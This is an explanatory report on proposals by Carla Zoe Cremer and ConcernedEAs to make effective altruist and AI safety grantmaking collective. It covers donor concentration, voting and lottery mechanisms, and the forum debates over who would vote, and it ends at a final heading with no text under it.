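# Proposals to democratize effective altruist grantmaking, including AI safety funding

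## Who decides where the money goes, and what did the critics object to?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Its donors pay for much of the world's work on AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. A few donors and their grantmakers, the people and organizations that choose projects for them, decide where this money goes. Since 2021, critics, chiefly the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer and an anonymous group called ConcernedEAs, have proposed collective grantmaking instead, in which a group wider than the donor and the donor's staff makes or shares the funding decision.

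Effective altruism became known for its work in global health. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, directs donors to charities that hand out bednets, malaria medicine and vitamin A. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits that work with saving about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries.

AI became a concern for effective altruist donors through an argument about impartiality. Longtermists argue that if a person's place of birth should not affect how much a donor cares about them, neither should their date of birth. Because most of the people who could ever live have not been born, longtermists conclude that an event that ended humanity would be far worse than its immediate death toll suggests. This reasoning led donors toward existential risks, which could destroy humanity or permanently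 ruin its prospects, and many came to see advanced AI as the most pressing. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported that new funds were putting millions of dollars into such far-future threats, while critics in philosophy and philanthropy complained that the movement preferred abstract math to structural problems.

### How a grant gets made

In the standard case, an applicant submits a proposal, a grantmaker investigates it and writes a recommendation, and the donor approves the payment. The largest EA-linked grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who still supply most of its money. Its staff usually find grants through their own research rather than applications, according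 to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a smaller funder. Of the 119 people who work on its grants, 43 are on AI teams. It invites applications for some kinds of project and promises a decision on those within three months. Among other funders, the Astralis Foundation takes no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, does not respond to most proposals.

Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, including AI. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) put Coefficient Giving's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion over three years.

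The donor's approval is the step outsiders see least, but it can limit what gets funded. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, according to *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum thread by an Open Philanthropy staff member. The staff member thought this limit made little practical difference, because promising proposals of that kind were scarcer than money and Open Philanthropy regularly recommended them to other donors. Still, when Open Philanthropy appealed for new donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, one reason it gave was that they could support areas and organizations that Good Ventures was not well placed to back.

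The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) provided a more visible case in October 2026. SFF organizes grants for the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn and, since this year, Moskovitz, and relies on twelve part-time recommenders. Three days after announcing its main round, it withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, and its donors declined to pay the remainder.

### One donor after another

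In 2022 the movement had two principal donors, both billionaires. According to The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism*, Moskovitz gave more than $440 million through Open Philanthropy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had pledged $160 million through the FTX Future Fund. FTX collapsed in a fraud that November. More than a million people lost money, and dozens of projects could no longer use grants they had received or were counting on. *The good delusion* (2022) reported that the Future Fund's team resigned en masse. William MacAskill, the philosopher who had co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and first drawn Bankman-Fried into the movement, was among those who left.

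The loss left Open Philanthropy dominant. In June 2023, MacAskill estimated in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* that it allocated around 70% of the money for EA movement-building, which includes student groups and career advice and is separate from AI safety research. A movement-building project that cost $1 million a year or more probably needed its support. MacAskill also listed 17 people, including himself, who would count as senior figures. All of them had held positions at Open Philanthropy or senior positions at Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then housed most movement-building work.

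MacAskill did not regard this as central control. Nobody owns the name "effective altruism", the movement has no chief executive, and Open Philanthropy had paid for projects that competed with established EA organizations. He wanted more large donors and a regranting program, in which a donor gives chosen individuals their own budgets for making grants. But he doubted that concentration would go away, because wealth is so unequal that one or a few funders will very likely supply most of the money in any movement like this one.

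Manifund compiled the most recent AI safety figures on 1 November 2026, and many of them are best guesses from public information. The table shows seven of the thirteen funders.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mostly Tuna and Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Wealthy donors it advises |
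| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | More than a dozen pooled donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donors to its programs |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Donors to the fund |
| All thirteen | about $566m | about $1.85bn | |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the total in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Both percentages are rough. The $409 million combines two of its funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 is $351 million, which would make its share about 69%. The $1 billion for 2026 also covers every kind of catastrophic risk. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another.

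Coefficient's falling share also overstates how far control has spread. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round, and he is one of the named donors behind Lightcone Commons, a new grant round that expects to distribute about $45 million. The fund at the bottom of the table was until recently the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds run from within the movement. For years it was where individual researchers could ask for small grants. In August 2026 it announced that it was closing and would spend its last $2.8 million or so mainly through Lightcone Commons.

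### The money of 2026

A much larger source of money is now opening up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that its seven co-founders had promised to donate 80% of their wealth, though other accounts say 80% of their equity. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company matched early employees' donations three to one, and that about half of its employees take part in donation matching. Olson also notes that the founders and some employees have close ties to EA.

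On 18 October 2026, Anthropic itself pledged 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with a further 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Olson calculated that the 5% would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. It would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation given in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press story from just after the listing.

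The fund's legal form gives outsiders little power over it. It is to be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, rather than a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. Unlike a US private foundation, such a company does not have to publish its grants each year. Anthropic chose this form so that it could move between kinds of giving, such as grants to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. It said that none of the fund's Anthropic shares would pay for lobbying or political giving.

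On 26 October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the transfer still needed stockholders' approval. Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or choose its recipients.

It is unclear how much of this will reach AI safety. Anthropic gave help for workers displaced by AI as an example of what its fund could support, and said its own safety research would stay inside the company. The founders and staff may well give more to the field than the fund does. Even a small fraction of the total would matter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company put the fund and the earlier pledges together at roughly 20% of its shares. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, that is $300 billion, and 1% of it in a year would exceed everything the thirteen funders above expect to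 give in 2026.

More donors would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz, though many of the new ones would share an employer and a source of wealth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI companies, so a crash in AI valuations could hit most of the field's donors at once. The prospect of new donors has also revived a worry from before the FTX collapse, that easy money was attracting people who only pretended to share the movement's aims. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* describes that debate and its abrupt end. From outside the movement, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) objects that the money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

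### *Democratising Risk*, the paper and the post

Cremer had been a committed effective altruist. In 2017, when she was 22, the German magazine *Stern* profiled her as someone who had once sold fair-trade coffee for charity and had since turned to what she considered more effective ways of helping. In December 2021 she and Luke Kemp, another existential risk researcher, released a paper called *Democratising Risk*. She announced it on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in a post titled *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). The paper was about how to study existential risk, and the demands about funding were in the post, though readers have often confused the two.

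In the paper, Cremer and Kemp argued that the field lacked a rigorous and safe method. They focused on what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the field's original and most influential framework, and tried to show how its moral values had become mixed into its analysis of risk. One of their examples was differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones. They asked why this should be more feasible than banning the dangerous ones, and Cremer later added that it had become central to policy with almost no peer-reviewed support. Cremer and Kemp argued for more democracy in the field because people with other values could reach different conclusions about which risks to run.

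Cremer went further in the post, writing that EA needed to diversify its funding by "breaking up big funding bodies" and to allow "bottom-up control over how funding is distributed", among other reforms. She based this partly on what had happened to the paper, which had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. The authors had picked about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be skeptical. Some of those who saw the paper, often senior scholars, then tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. They privately told the authors that people could lose their EA funding for criticizing central figures, and mentioned Open Philanthropy as an example.

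"We don't know if these concerns are warranted," Cremer wrote. She gave no instance of a funder punishing a critic, but her case does not depend on one. If senior people believe that criticism will lose them grants, they will discourage it, and the field will lose that criticism even if they are wrong. The post's evidence is the authors' own account of private conversations, without names. This is reasonable evidence that the fear existed, but much weaker evidence of how funders behave.

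Funders replied in the thread. MacAskill said he was sorry people had discouraged publication and offered to find money for anyone who wanted to write in-depth criticism of EA or longtermism. A grantmaker whom other commenters called Nick wrote that raising such criticisms "wouldn't count as a black mark" in his funding decisions. A commenter from Open Philanthropy agreed, was glad the paper had appeared, and said that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for that organization. The head of EA Funds said it was also interested in funding critiques. A later refusal would have embarrassed these funders because they had made their commitments publicly, but the commitments were individuals' statements of intent, which applicants could not check or enforce.

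Other readers objected to the paper itself. A commenter called Rubi thought it tried to cover too much and often made assertions without arguing for them. Another said that Cremer and Kemp had misread the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had discussed extreme surveillance as a possible response to a hypothetical danger and had set out its risks at length. Cremer replied that policymakers' reading of him was what mattered. One reader considered the paper well within the normal range of academic dissent but found the post's demands more radical and hard to interpret. This reader pointed out that most of the big funders were private foundations and asked who was supposed to break them up.

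Commenters in the thread also disagreed about what a funder can reasonably ask of the people it pays. Rubi argued that funders have a responsibility not to spread harmful bad arguments. Guy Raveh replied that money for research should never depend on agreeing with the funder. Someone objected that an animal rights funder can surely prefer applicants who care about animals. Raveh doubted that such a preference would stay limited to shared values. A funder that starts by asking for a shared premise and then keeps judging the work may end up selecting for its own conclusions. This worry is strongest where one funder pays for most of a field, because researchers it rejects have few other sources of funding.

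### What Cremer took from FTX

Eleven months later, the FTX collapse gave her a different kind of example. In January 2023 Vox published Cremer's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), in which she recalled telling a podcast the previous May that EA had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". She argued that people with good intentions will still take reckless risks if nothing around them is built to stop them, so a movement that handles large sums needs rules and bodies that restrain its powerful members, whoever they are. According to a reader's summary under Griffes's (2023) forum link to the article, she did not think longtermism or utilitarianism had been the main driver of what Bankman-Fried did. She wanted the movement to rebuild in a humbler and more decentralized form.

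*Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* similarly faulted EA for a culture that "fails to constrain funders' control over philanthropy". Cremer also reported what people inside the movement had told her. Forum readers of *How effective altruists ignored risk* picked out one line that described EA as a "weird ideological cartel" in which anyone who disagreed with the power holders was wasting their time. Like the warnings of 2021, this testimony is anonymous and cannot show how common the feeling was.

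FTX supports part of her argument more strongly than the rest. The movement had come to rely on a donor whose conduct it had no means of checking, and able, well-meaning people close to him had not protected it. MacAskill, who had offered in 2021 to find money for critics, was on the Future Fund's team when it resigned. Closer scrutiny of donors and more independent sources of money address that failure directly. But a wider vote on the Future Fund's grants would not have uncovered the fraud, which took place at the exchange, so the case for letting more people choose the grants has to rest on other grounds.

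## What did Cremer and ConcernedEAs propose, and how would it work?

Cremer listed her proposed reforms well before FTX collapsed. Several grantmakers had said in the *Democratising Risk* thread that they would pay for criticism of EA, and she responded with *EA Structural Reforms*, a list she first circulated among funders. It includes almost no reasons for the reforms, because Cremer wanted a clear signal that typing them out was worth her time.

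### Cremer's list

List A holds the ideas Cremer was "pretty sure about". She wanted EA institutions to hire someone full time to work out different ways of implementing these ideas and then put one into practice. List B holds ideas, such as giving journalists full access to EA institutions, that she thought deserved research and concrete proposals before anyone decided on them.

Much of List A would look ordinary in a large charity or public agency. It includes whistleblower protection, a public list of each institution's funding sources and detailed reporting of conflicts of interest in grantmaking. Cremer also wanted every EA institution to halve its reliance on EA money within five years, so that it would have to convince outsiders that its work was good. She later told critics on the EA Forum, writing as CarlaZoeC, that these were standard measures against misconduct in big bureaucracies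 and that she didn't consider them her own ideas.

Cremer's proposal on funding was more ambitious. She wanted EA to make its funding decisions collectively within five years. She put this on List A, and put a related proposal, to take strategic, funding and hiring decisions away from an institution's director or chief executive, on List B. She was apparently more confident that a wider group should choose grants than that EA organizations should be run democratically, although the two proposals overlap when the organization is a grantmaker.

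Cremer's plan starts with experiments in which funders would set aside small pots of money in a "safe cause area" and hand out each pot by a different collective method. She did not define "safe". If it means an area where a bad grant does little harm beyond wasting money, AI safety would probably not be the first area tested, because some AI safety projects could make matters worse. Subject-matter experts would take part in every decision, and each method would weight their views "appropriately".

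Alongside the pots, random samples of effective altruists would evaluate the decisions of one existing funding committee. This is a form of sortition, the selection of a decision-making panel by lottery from a defined population. Cremer described the samples as an accountability layer through which the committee's decisions would pass, but did not say whether they could overturn grants or only comment on them. The power to overturn grants would in effect make them a second committee, while comments would leave the existing committee's powers intact but give it a reason to explain its decisions.

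Every method would have a deliberation phase, in which people collect arguments and weigh them in public, followed by a vote. The vote could follow majority rule or a more elaborate system such as quadratic voting. Who took part would depend on the cause area and the kind of choice. Some decisions would go to experts and a random sample of effective altruists, and others to anyone in the movement "or beyond". Cremer did not say which decisions should go to which group. Presumably the smaller group would decide on technical AI safety grants, and the larger one would decide how to divide money between AI and global health.

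In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer recalled spending an hour in MacAskill's office in February 2022 arguing for reforms of this kind. Afterwards she emailed him and his team steps for gathering data and building prototypes, and offered to advise if they hired someone else to lead the work. By her account, MacAskill said he was busy and would forward the email to his team, and nobody followed up.

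### What *Doing EA Better* added

ConcernedEAs copied Cremer's funding plan almost word for word. Their post, *Doing EA Better*, appeared on 17 January 2023, two months after FTX went bankrupt, though they had written most of it before the crash. It ran to more than 20,000 words and had about ten contributors, most of whom worked on existential risk. The contributors stayed anonymous because they thought they could lose their careers and funding for such deep criticism. They also wrote that EA's leaders had rejected, with little explanation, even small experiments in collective decision-making, which is a stronger charge than Cremer's account of an unanswered email.

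ConcernedEAs were bolder than Cremer in several places. They put an asterisk beside the reforms they were less sure about, but they left her List B proposal on directors and chief executives unmarked and set a three-year deadline for it. They also proposed splitting the big funding bodies, including Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, into smaller independent ones within three years. Cremer had called for a breakup in her 2021 post but left it off her list.

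ConcernedEAs also wanted donors to commit a large proportion of their wealth to EA bodies, or to trusts that EA bodies control. This would protect the movement's finances against a donor's change of fortune, and ConcernedEAs saw it as a costly signal that the donor supported EA's ideas. Donors would be giving up more than under anything on Cremer's list, because they cannot easily take back money they have handed over, whereas they can stop following a panel's advice.

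For the experimental pots they suggested rotating panels and forms of lottocracy, or rule by people chosen at random. They also proposed a funding lottery, which would choose projects, rather than panel members, at random. Grantmakers would remove bad-faith and plainly weak applications, then draw the winners from the rest. If 30 applications remained and there was money for ten, each would have a one-in-three chance, whatever a grantmaker thought of the applicant's opinions. Applicants who feared being penalized for criticizing a funder would only have to pass the initial screening. ConcernedEAs hoped that this would reduce bias and conservatism in what gets funded. They marked the idea with an asterisk, limited it to a certain proportion of EA's funds, and wanted the results compared with those of ordinary grantmaking. Research funders have been considering similar schemes. The Research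 on Research Institute's *‘Lottery First’ methods* announces a session for them on replacing part of the usual ranking with random selection.

ConcernedEAs also wanted grantmaking organizations to commission independent evaluations of their grantmakers' track records within six months. It knew of no good information on whether grantmakers could predict which projects would succeed, or whether they were getting better at it.

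Finally, ConcernedEAs proposed that EA institutions consider referenda on their most consequential decisions. As an example, they wrote that MacAskill had tried to broker a deal between Bankman-Fried and Elon Musk over the purchase of Twitter. They said the deal could have taken large sums from other EA projects, and that MacAskill and Bankman-Fried seemed to have decided to pursue it alone.

ConcernedEAs proposed that the members of an organization decide how to run it, and that assemblies or polls of the wider membership settle questions affecting the whole movement. They wrote that having everyone in EA vote on every decision "would be silly". In replies on the forum, they added that they had never proposed giving a vote to anyone who asked. They suggested limiting eligibility to people who had shown commitment, for instance by donating part of their income or working at an EA organization.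 They pictured a randomly chosen assembly discussing broad strategic questions about part of one EA-related fund.

Random selection would make such an assembly hard to capture. In a hypothetical assembly with 20 seats and 5,000 eligible people, an outside group would need 250 of its own people on the list to expect one seat. But an assembly that discusses part of one fund is a much smaller change than EA making its funding decisions collectively within five years. ConcernedEAs defended the assembly when critics pressed them and kept the five-year goal among their reforms, though the case for the assembly does not by itself justify that goal.

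### Why they wanted more people to decide

Cremer argued mainly that having more people make the important decisions would, on average, reduce risk, because a good procedure can set one person's bias against another's. "Under the right conditions, individual inaccuracy can contribute to collective accuracy," she wrote. She was impressed that Taiwan's government was experimenting with online debating platforms to improve policy, and she told critics to engage with scholars such as Landemore, and Hong and Page, before dismissing the idea that large groups can reason well.

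ConcernedEAs drew on the same research on collective intelligence. They argued that groups solve hard problems better when their members are diverse, feel able to speak up and take in information from many sources, though they later conceded that they had overstated how many kinds of diversity help. They described EA as the opposite of such a group, and its typical member as a white man in his twenties or thirties from an upper-middle-class family, with a degree from an elite university.

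This description weakens the case for their own remedy. Errors cancel out only if people make different ones, and a random sample of a very uniform movement would share much of its uniformity. The argument is therefore stronger for panels that include outsiders than for panels of effective altruists. Cremer's "or beyond" would allow outsiders, and ConcernedEAs wanted more of them among EA's staff and reviewers, but the assembly they described in their replies would draw on committed members.

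*Doing EA Better* also argues that funders working on existential risk should diversify their grants, choosing a robust allocation over an optimal one. An optimal allocation is the best one available if the funder's information and assumptions are correct, while a robust allocation stays close to the best even if some of them are wrong. ConcernedEAs thought that aiming for the optimum worked well for malaria, where conditions are fairly stable and predictable. Existential risk lacks those conditions, and experts disagree about the facts and values involved. ConcernedEAs argued that even someone who strongly agreed with Open Philanthropy's focus on AI and engineered pandemics should therefore want funders to diversify.

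That is a good argument for having many funders who use different methods, but a weaker one for voting, because a panel that ranks every project and funds the top ones still relies on one set of judgments. Splitting up the large funders or awarding some grants by lottery would spread the risk more directly.

ConcernedEAs also wanted to protect EA's priorities from its donors' interests. They found it suspicious that a movement funded by technology fortunes had settled on AI as its main concern, preferred technical solutions and gave little support to banning projects that aim at human-level AI. They accepted that this might be a coincidence and that the priorities might be right. They were also suspicious of themselves, because EA's conclusions had led to well-paid work for people with their own backgrounds and tastes. A panel of effective altruists would weaken donors' influence over grants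 but would not remove this second source of bias.

### A vote among five panelists

Much in these plans depends on the voting rule, but neither Cremer nor ConcernedEAs explained quadratic voting, the most unusual rule they named. Each voter has a fixed budget of credits to spread over many options, and casting *v* votes on one option takes *v*² credits. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and seven take 49. Because each extra vote takes more credits than the last (the seventh alone takes 13), voters have a reason to spend heavily only on what matters most to them.

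Suppose five panelists must choose between projects P and Q, and each has a budget of credits that must also cover several other decisions. Three mildly prefer P, and each spends 4 credits to buy two votes. The other two strongly prefer Q, and each spends 49 credits to buy seven votes.

| Voting rule | Votes for P | Votes for Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 3 | 2 | P |
| Quadratic voting | 6 | 14 | Q |
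| Quadratic, one P supporter's votes count five times | 14 | 14 | Tie |
| Quadratic, one P supporter's votes count six times | 16 | 14 | P |

Quadratic voting lets two people who care a great deal outvote three who do not. P's supporters could have prevented this by spending 25 credits each, for 15 votes in total, but they would then have had less to spend on decisions they cared about more. If this were the panel's only decision, nobody would have a reason to save credits. With equal budgets, all five would spend everything and get the same number of votes, so P would again win by simple majority.

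The last two rows show the effect of giving an expert extra weight. If the panel multiplies one P supporter's votes by *w*, P receives 2*w* + 4 votes and wins only when *w* is greater than 5. If the panel instead gives the expert *w* times as many credits, and the expert spends *w* times as many on P, the expert's votes grow only with the square root of *w*, so *w* must exceed 25 for P to win. Under one person, one vote, an expert who favored Q could reverse the result with any weight above 2.

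The outcome can depend on how "weighed appropriately" is interpreted. Cremer and ConcernedEAs did not specify how much weight experts should get, who counts as an expert, or who decides that. If the experts get enough weight, they make the decision and the panel's other members have no influence on it.

### Which proposals need a donor's consent?

ConcernedEAs wrote that solving EA's structural problems would require "the consent of those most empowered by those structures", and they ended their argument by addressing the movement's leaders directly. Some of their proposals need much less consent than others. The deadlines in the table come from *Doing EA Better*.

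| Proposal | Deadline | Would a donor have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Small pots for experiments | First step toward the five-year goal | Only the donor who pays for the pot |
| A random panel that comments on a committee's grants | Alongside the pots | No, though the committee would have to cooperate |
| Collective decisions on all EA funding | 5 years | Yes |
| Splitting up the large funders | 3 years | In practice, yes |
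| Moving donors' wealth into EA-controlled trusts | None | Yes |
| Awarding some grants by lottery | None | Yes, unless a fund's managers already control the money |
| Outside evaluation of grantmakers | 6 months | No |
| Referenda on the largest decisions | None | Only if the result is binding |
| Institutions halving their reliance on EA money | 5 years | No |

Breaking up a large funder could, alone, leave the same donors in control. If Open Philanthropy had become three organizations in 2023, all three would still have needed Moskovitz and Tuna's money, and the couple could have kept approving or refusing grants. A fund that has already collected many people's donations, such as EA Funds, has more freedom. Its managers could let a panel choose the grants without asking each donor, although donors who disliked the results could give elsewhere.

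In the Twitter example, a referendum could have bound Bankman-Fried only if he had agreed to it beforehand, because he and everyone around him treated the fortune he would have been spending as his own.

Recipients can refuse a donor's money without anyone's permission. Cremer agreed that the FTX collapse did not prove her reforms right, but she thought that with more distributed funding, more cautious people might have had a say in whether to take Bankman-Fried's money. ConcernedEAs wanted funding bodies to publish a list of the sources they would turn down.

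Before it collapsed, the FTX Future Fund went further than most donors by running a regranting program. Cremer was pleased with the program, though as far as she knew nobody collected data on how well it worked. ConcernedEAs called it an admirable step but pointed out that the fund chose the regranters and still had to approve their grants.

### Later versions

Some writers on the EA Forum looked for changes that donors would accept more easily. In April 2022, MathiasKB argued in *Issues with centralised grantmaking* that about a dozen people were granting hundreds of millions of dollars and would have many blind spots, however able they were. He wanted other structures to supplement central grantmaking.

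Another forum writer suggested letting the community vote on grants that the funder rated just above or just below its bar for funding. The funder would risk little and the community would gain little power, because the funder already considers either decision on these grants nearly as good. The voters would be forum users with enough karma, a measure of how popular their posts and comments are, or people admitted to EA Global, the movement's main conference. ConcernedEAs had criticized both criteria, because high-karma users' votes already counted for up to 16 times as much as other people's and a very small group controlled admission to the conference. The same writer also proposed a pooled fund in which ordinary members would vote on how to spend their own donations, which would not require any large donor's agreement.

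A January 2023 proposal borrowed from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and National Science Foundation. At the NIH, a panel of paid experts reviews applications largely independently, then meets to discuss and score them, and officials use the scores to decide what to fund. An EA funder could make this process as short or long as it liked, from a ten-minute form sent to three experts to a full panel meeting. The funder would choose which questions to send to reviewers and would make the final decision. This would give grantmakers a wider range of advice while leaving the donor's power intact, and the proposal's author acknowledged that it did not democratize funding in the sense of letting members vote.

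*Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform*, a forum post from 27 January 2023, said that the reform proposals lacked detail. It estimated that twelve detailed write-ups would cost about $15,300, assuming 17 hours each at $60 an hour, plus 25% for contingencies. A funder that doubted the reforms could have paid that amount to find out what they would involve.

Calls to democratize EA continue. Vandaele (2025), in *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism*, shared a new series of essays by Bob Jacobs on criticisms of the movement and argued that an undemocratic EA would also be less effective. But the newest large grant round leaves power with donors. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* invites funders to defer to evaluators with strong track records and to split project costs with one another, but promises them full control over their giving and asks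 for no advance commitment.

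## Who would vote, and do donors owe them a say?

The day after ConcernedEAs published their proposals, Nick Whitaker (2023) replied on the EA Forum with *The EA community does not own its donors’ money*. He asked whom the reformers expected to change their behavior, and what they would do if those people refused. They could try to persuade Moskovitz to hand Open Philanthropy's money to a community panel, which Whitaker expected to fail. EA organizations could also jointly refuse Open Philanthropy's grants until it gave in. That would risk the livelihoods of dozens or even hundreds of people, and Whitaker thought it would probably reduce total giving by antagonizing the largest donor and deterring potential major donors.

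Some readers thought Whitaker was attacking something nobody had proposed. They said effective altruists have always told other people how to spend their money, and the reformers were doing the same to EA's own donors. Whitaker replied that he had read Cremer's list as possibly endorsing pressure from below, and apologized if that reading was uncharitable. Another commenter said persuasion leaves donors free to reject an argument, whereas a bloc can win a vote without making one. But a donor who agrees in advance to be bound by a vote has also accepted an argument. Without that agreement, the reformers have no way to make a donor comply.

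Whitaker considered EA Funds a more reasonable place for community input than a private foundation, since it was a program of Effective Ventures and so more of a community project. Several donors to EA Funds objected. They had given because expert managers would choose the grants, and some said they would stop if that changed. Whitaker agreed that a new fund would probably be better. One reader offered to give a little to such a fund to see whether independent decision-makers chose differently, and guessed there was perhaps a 25% chance that the usual grantmakers had a blind spot.

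### The people who gave up higher pay

A commenter from Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that Oliver Habryka heads, disputed Whitaker's title. The commenter argued that many people had joined EA on the informal understanding that some would do the work and others would earn or raise the money to pay for it. Donors can leave this arrangement at any time and keep the money, but researchers cannot get back the careers they gave up. The commenter concluded that the people who had done the work owned a substantial part of the funds, no matter whose bank account they were in.

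The commenter wanted each person's control over money to reflect the good they had achieved, rather than equal votes. The result would be very unequal, since a few people account for most of the good. Lightcone's pay policy was a partial attempt at a fair split. Lightcone offered staff 30% less than it thought they could earn in industry, so someone who could earn $200,000 would get $140,000.

A reply in the same thread imagined two workers. Alice gives up a lucrative career and ends up at an ineffective charity, while Bob never had such prospects and works at an effective one. If donors owe Alice something, they will waste money on her. If they owe money only for good work, they can fund good work without appealing to a deal. This is a good objection to repaying sacrifice, but the Lightcone commenter wanted to reward results, so Alice would get little under either view. The argument's larger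 weakness is that it lacks an explicit agreement. Another reader pointed out that effective altruists had helped Bankman-Fried set up his trading firm because they expected him to donate the profits, whereas Moskovitz made his fortune without them. Any claim based on an unwritten deal is therefore much weaker against Moskovitz, whose money most of the proposals concerned.

### Who would be on the electoral roll?

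Moskovitz joined the discussion. He had read Cremer's list and "seriously considered" collective funding, partly for what he called a selfish reason, that he did not like having the responsibility. He held back over the question of who would vote. He had asked Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, whose later organization, One Project, had come to see sortition as the best form of governance. Even Rosenstein thought it effectively impossible to define an electorate well for a group like EA. He thought the only good options were to draw a geographic boundary, so that the voters are people invested in living in a place, or to include the whole world.

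Without such a boundary, people could join just to direct the money. Moskovitz did not think membership dues would deter them. He mentioned that in 2015, people whose reasons he supported nearly took over the Sierra Club, an environmental group, in San Francisco. He also doubted that anyone could set membership rules before settling whether effective altruists had to be longtermists, or had to care about animals or shrimp. Rules that settled those questions would already decide much of what the voters were supposed to decide.

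His other example was weaker. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, listed a climate change fund as top-rated, and Moskovitz took this as a sign that a more democratic EA would drift toward popular causes. But Giving What We Can had based the rating on the work of evaluators it trusted, not on a vote, and the climate fund was one of twelve with that label. The fund's manager replied that its grants paid for advocacy meant to improve how the world's large climate budgets get spent, so a small grant had leverage because the cause was popular. Moskovitz said one could argue this for almost any cause and that many capable climate funders were already looking for such opportunities, though he agreed that some climate grants could meet Open Philanthropy's standard.

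Forum users suggested other electorates, including the forum's own users, with votes weighted by karma. A skeptic calculated that someone deliberately collecting karma might earn 40 to 60 points an hour. If each point controlled $10 of grants, an hour of posting would direct $400 to $600, which would give a student who cared only about climate change a reason to pretend to be an effective altruist. Others suggested counting only karma earned before the rules became public, or letting existing members nominate new ones. Moskovitz thought that occasional, unannounced rule changes could reduce this kind of manipulation. He also observed that each safeguard made the system less democratic, and that anyone who kept adding them would end up with an institution much like the existing ones.

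Moskovitz's comments complicate ConcernedEAs' charge that leaders had rejected even small experiments with little explanation. At least one very important person had looked into the idea and had reasons for his doubts. But he gave those reasons publicly only after the charge appeared, and they concerned the control of large sums, which are a much more attractive target than a small pot. He conceded that his research had been shallow, although he put a lot of weight on the doubts of a friend who knew the subject and favored sortition.

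ConcernedEAs asked Moskovitz whether he would support small trials and an investigation into where the community's boundary lay, and what result would change his mind. They suggested using Polis, an online tool for finding points of consensus in large groups. Moskovitz asked why they needed his blessing. He said they could start a fund with other donors, and Open Philanthropy might support it if its grants looked good. He would compare the expected value of the fund's grants with that of Open Philanthropy's own. He would not commit large sums beforehand because he did not expect the fund's grants to have the higher expected value.

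This left reformers free to try a panel, but if it found good projects that Open Philanthropy had wrongly dismissed, the people who had dismissed them would see those grants as worse. A fair comparison would need a judge other than the funder. It would also need donors willing to pay for the trial, and there were few large donors left to ask after FTX failed.

Another commenter worried that even a small trial would divide the movement. Members would have to decide whether people who build more capable AI systems could vote, and whether Bankman-Fried could vote from prison. The list of voters would soon look like an official list of effective altruists. Moskovitz replied that the community would bear these problems and could decide for itself whether the experiment was worth them.

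Moskovitz said he knew of no clear example of a non-geographic democracy that worked well and did a lot of good. EA has some small ones, such as EA Norway, whose members pay a yearly fee and whose general assembly elects the board and can change the statutes. But the fees roughly cover the cost of holding the assembly, and for several years most of the group's money came from a grant by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its members govern an organization, which is easier to defend against outsiders than a fund worth hundreds of millions of dollars. MacAskill wrote in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* that he thought a membership system for the whole movement would be extremely hard to set up, even if people wanted one, because no central body could enforce its decisions.

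### Why effective altruists rather than everyone?

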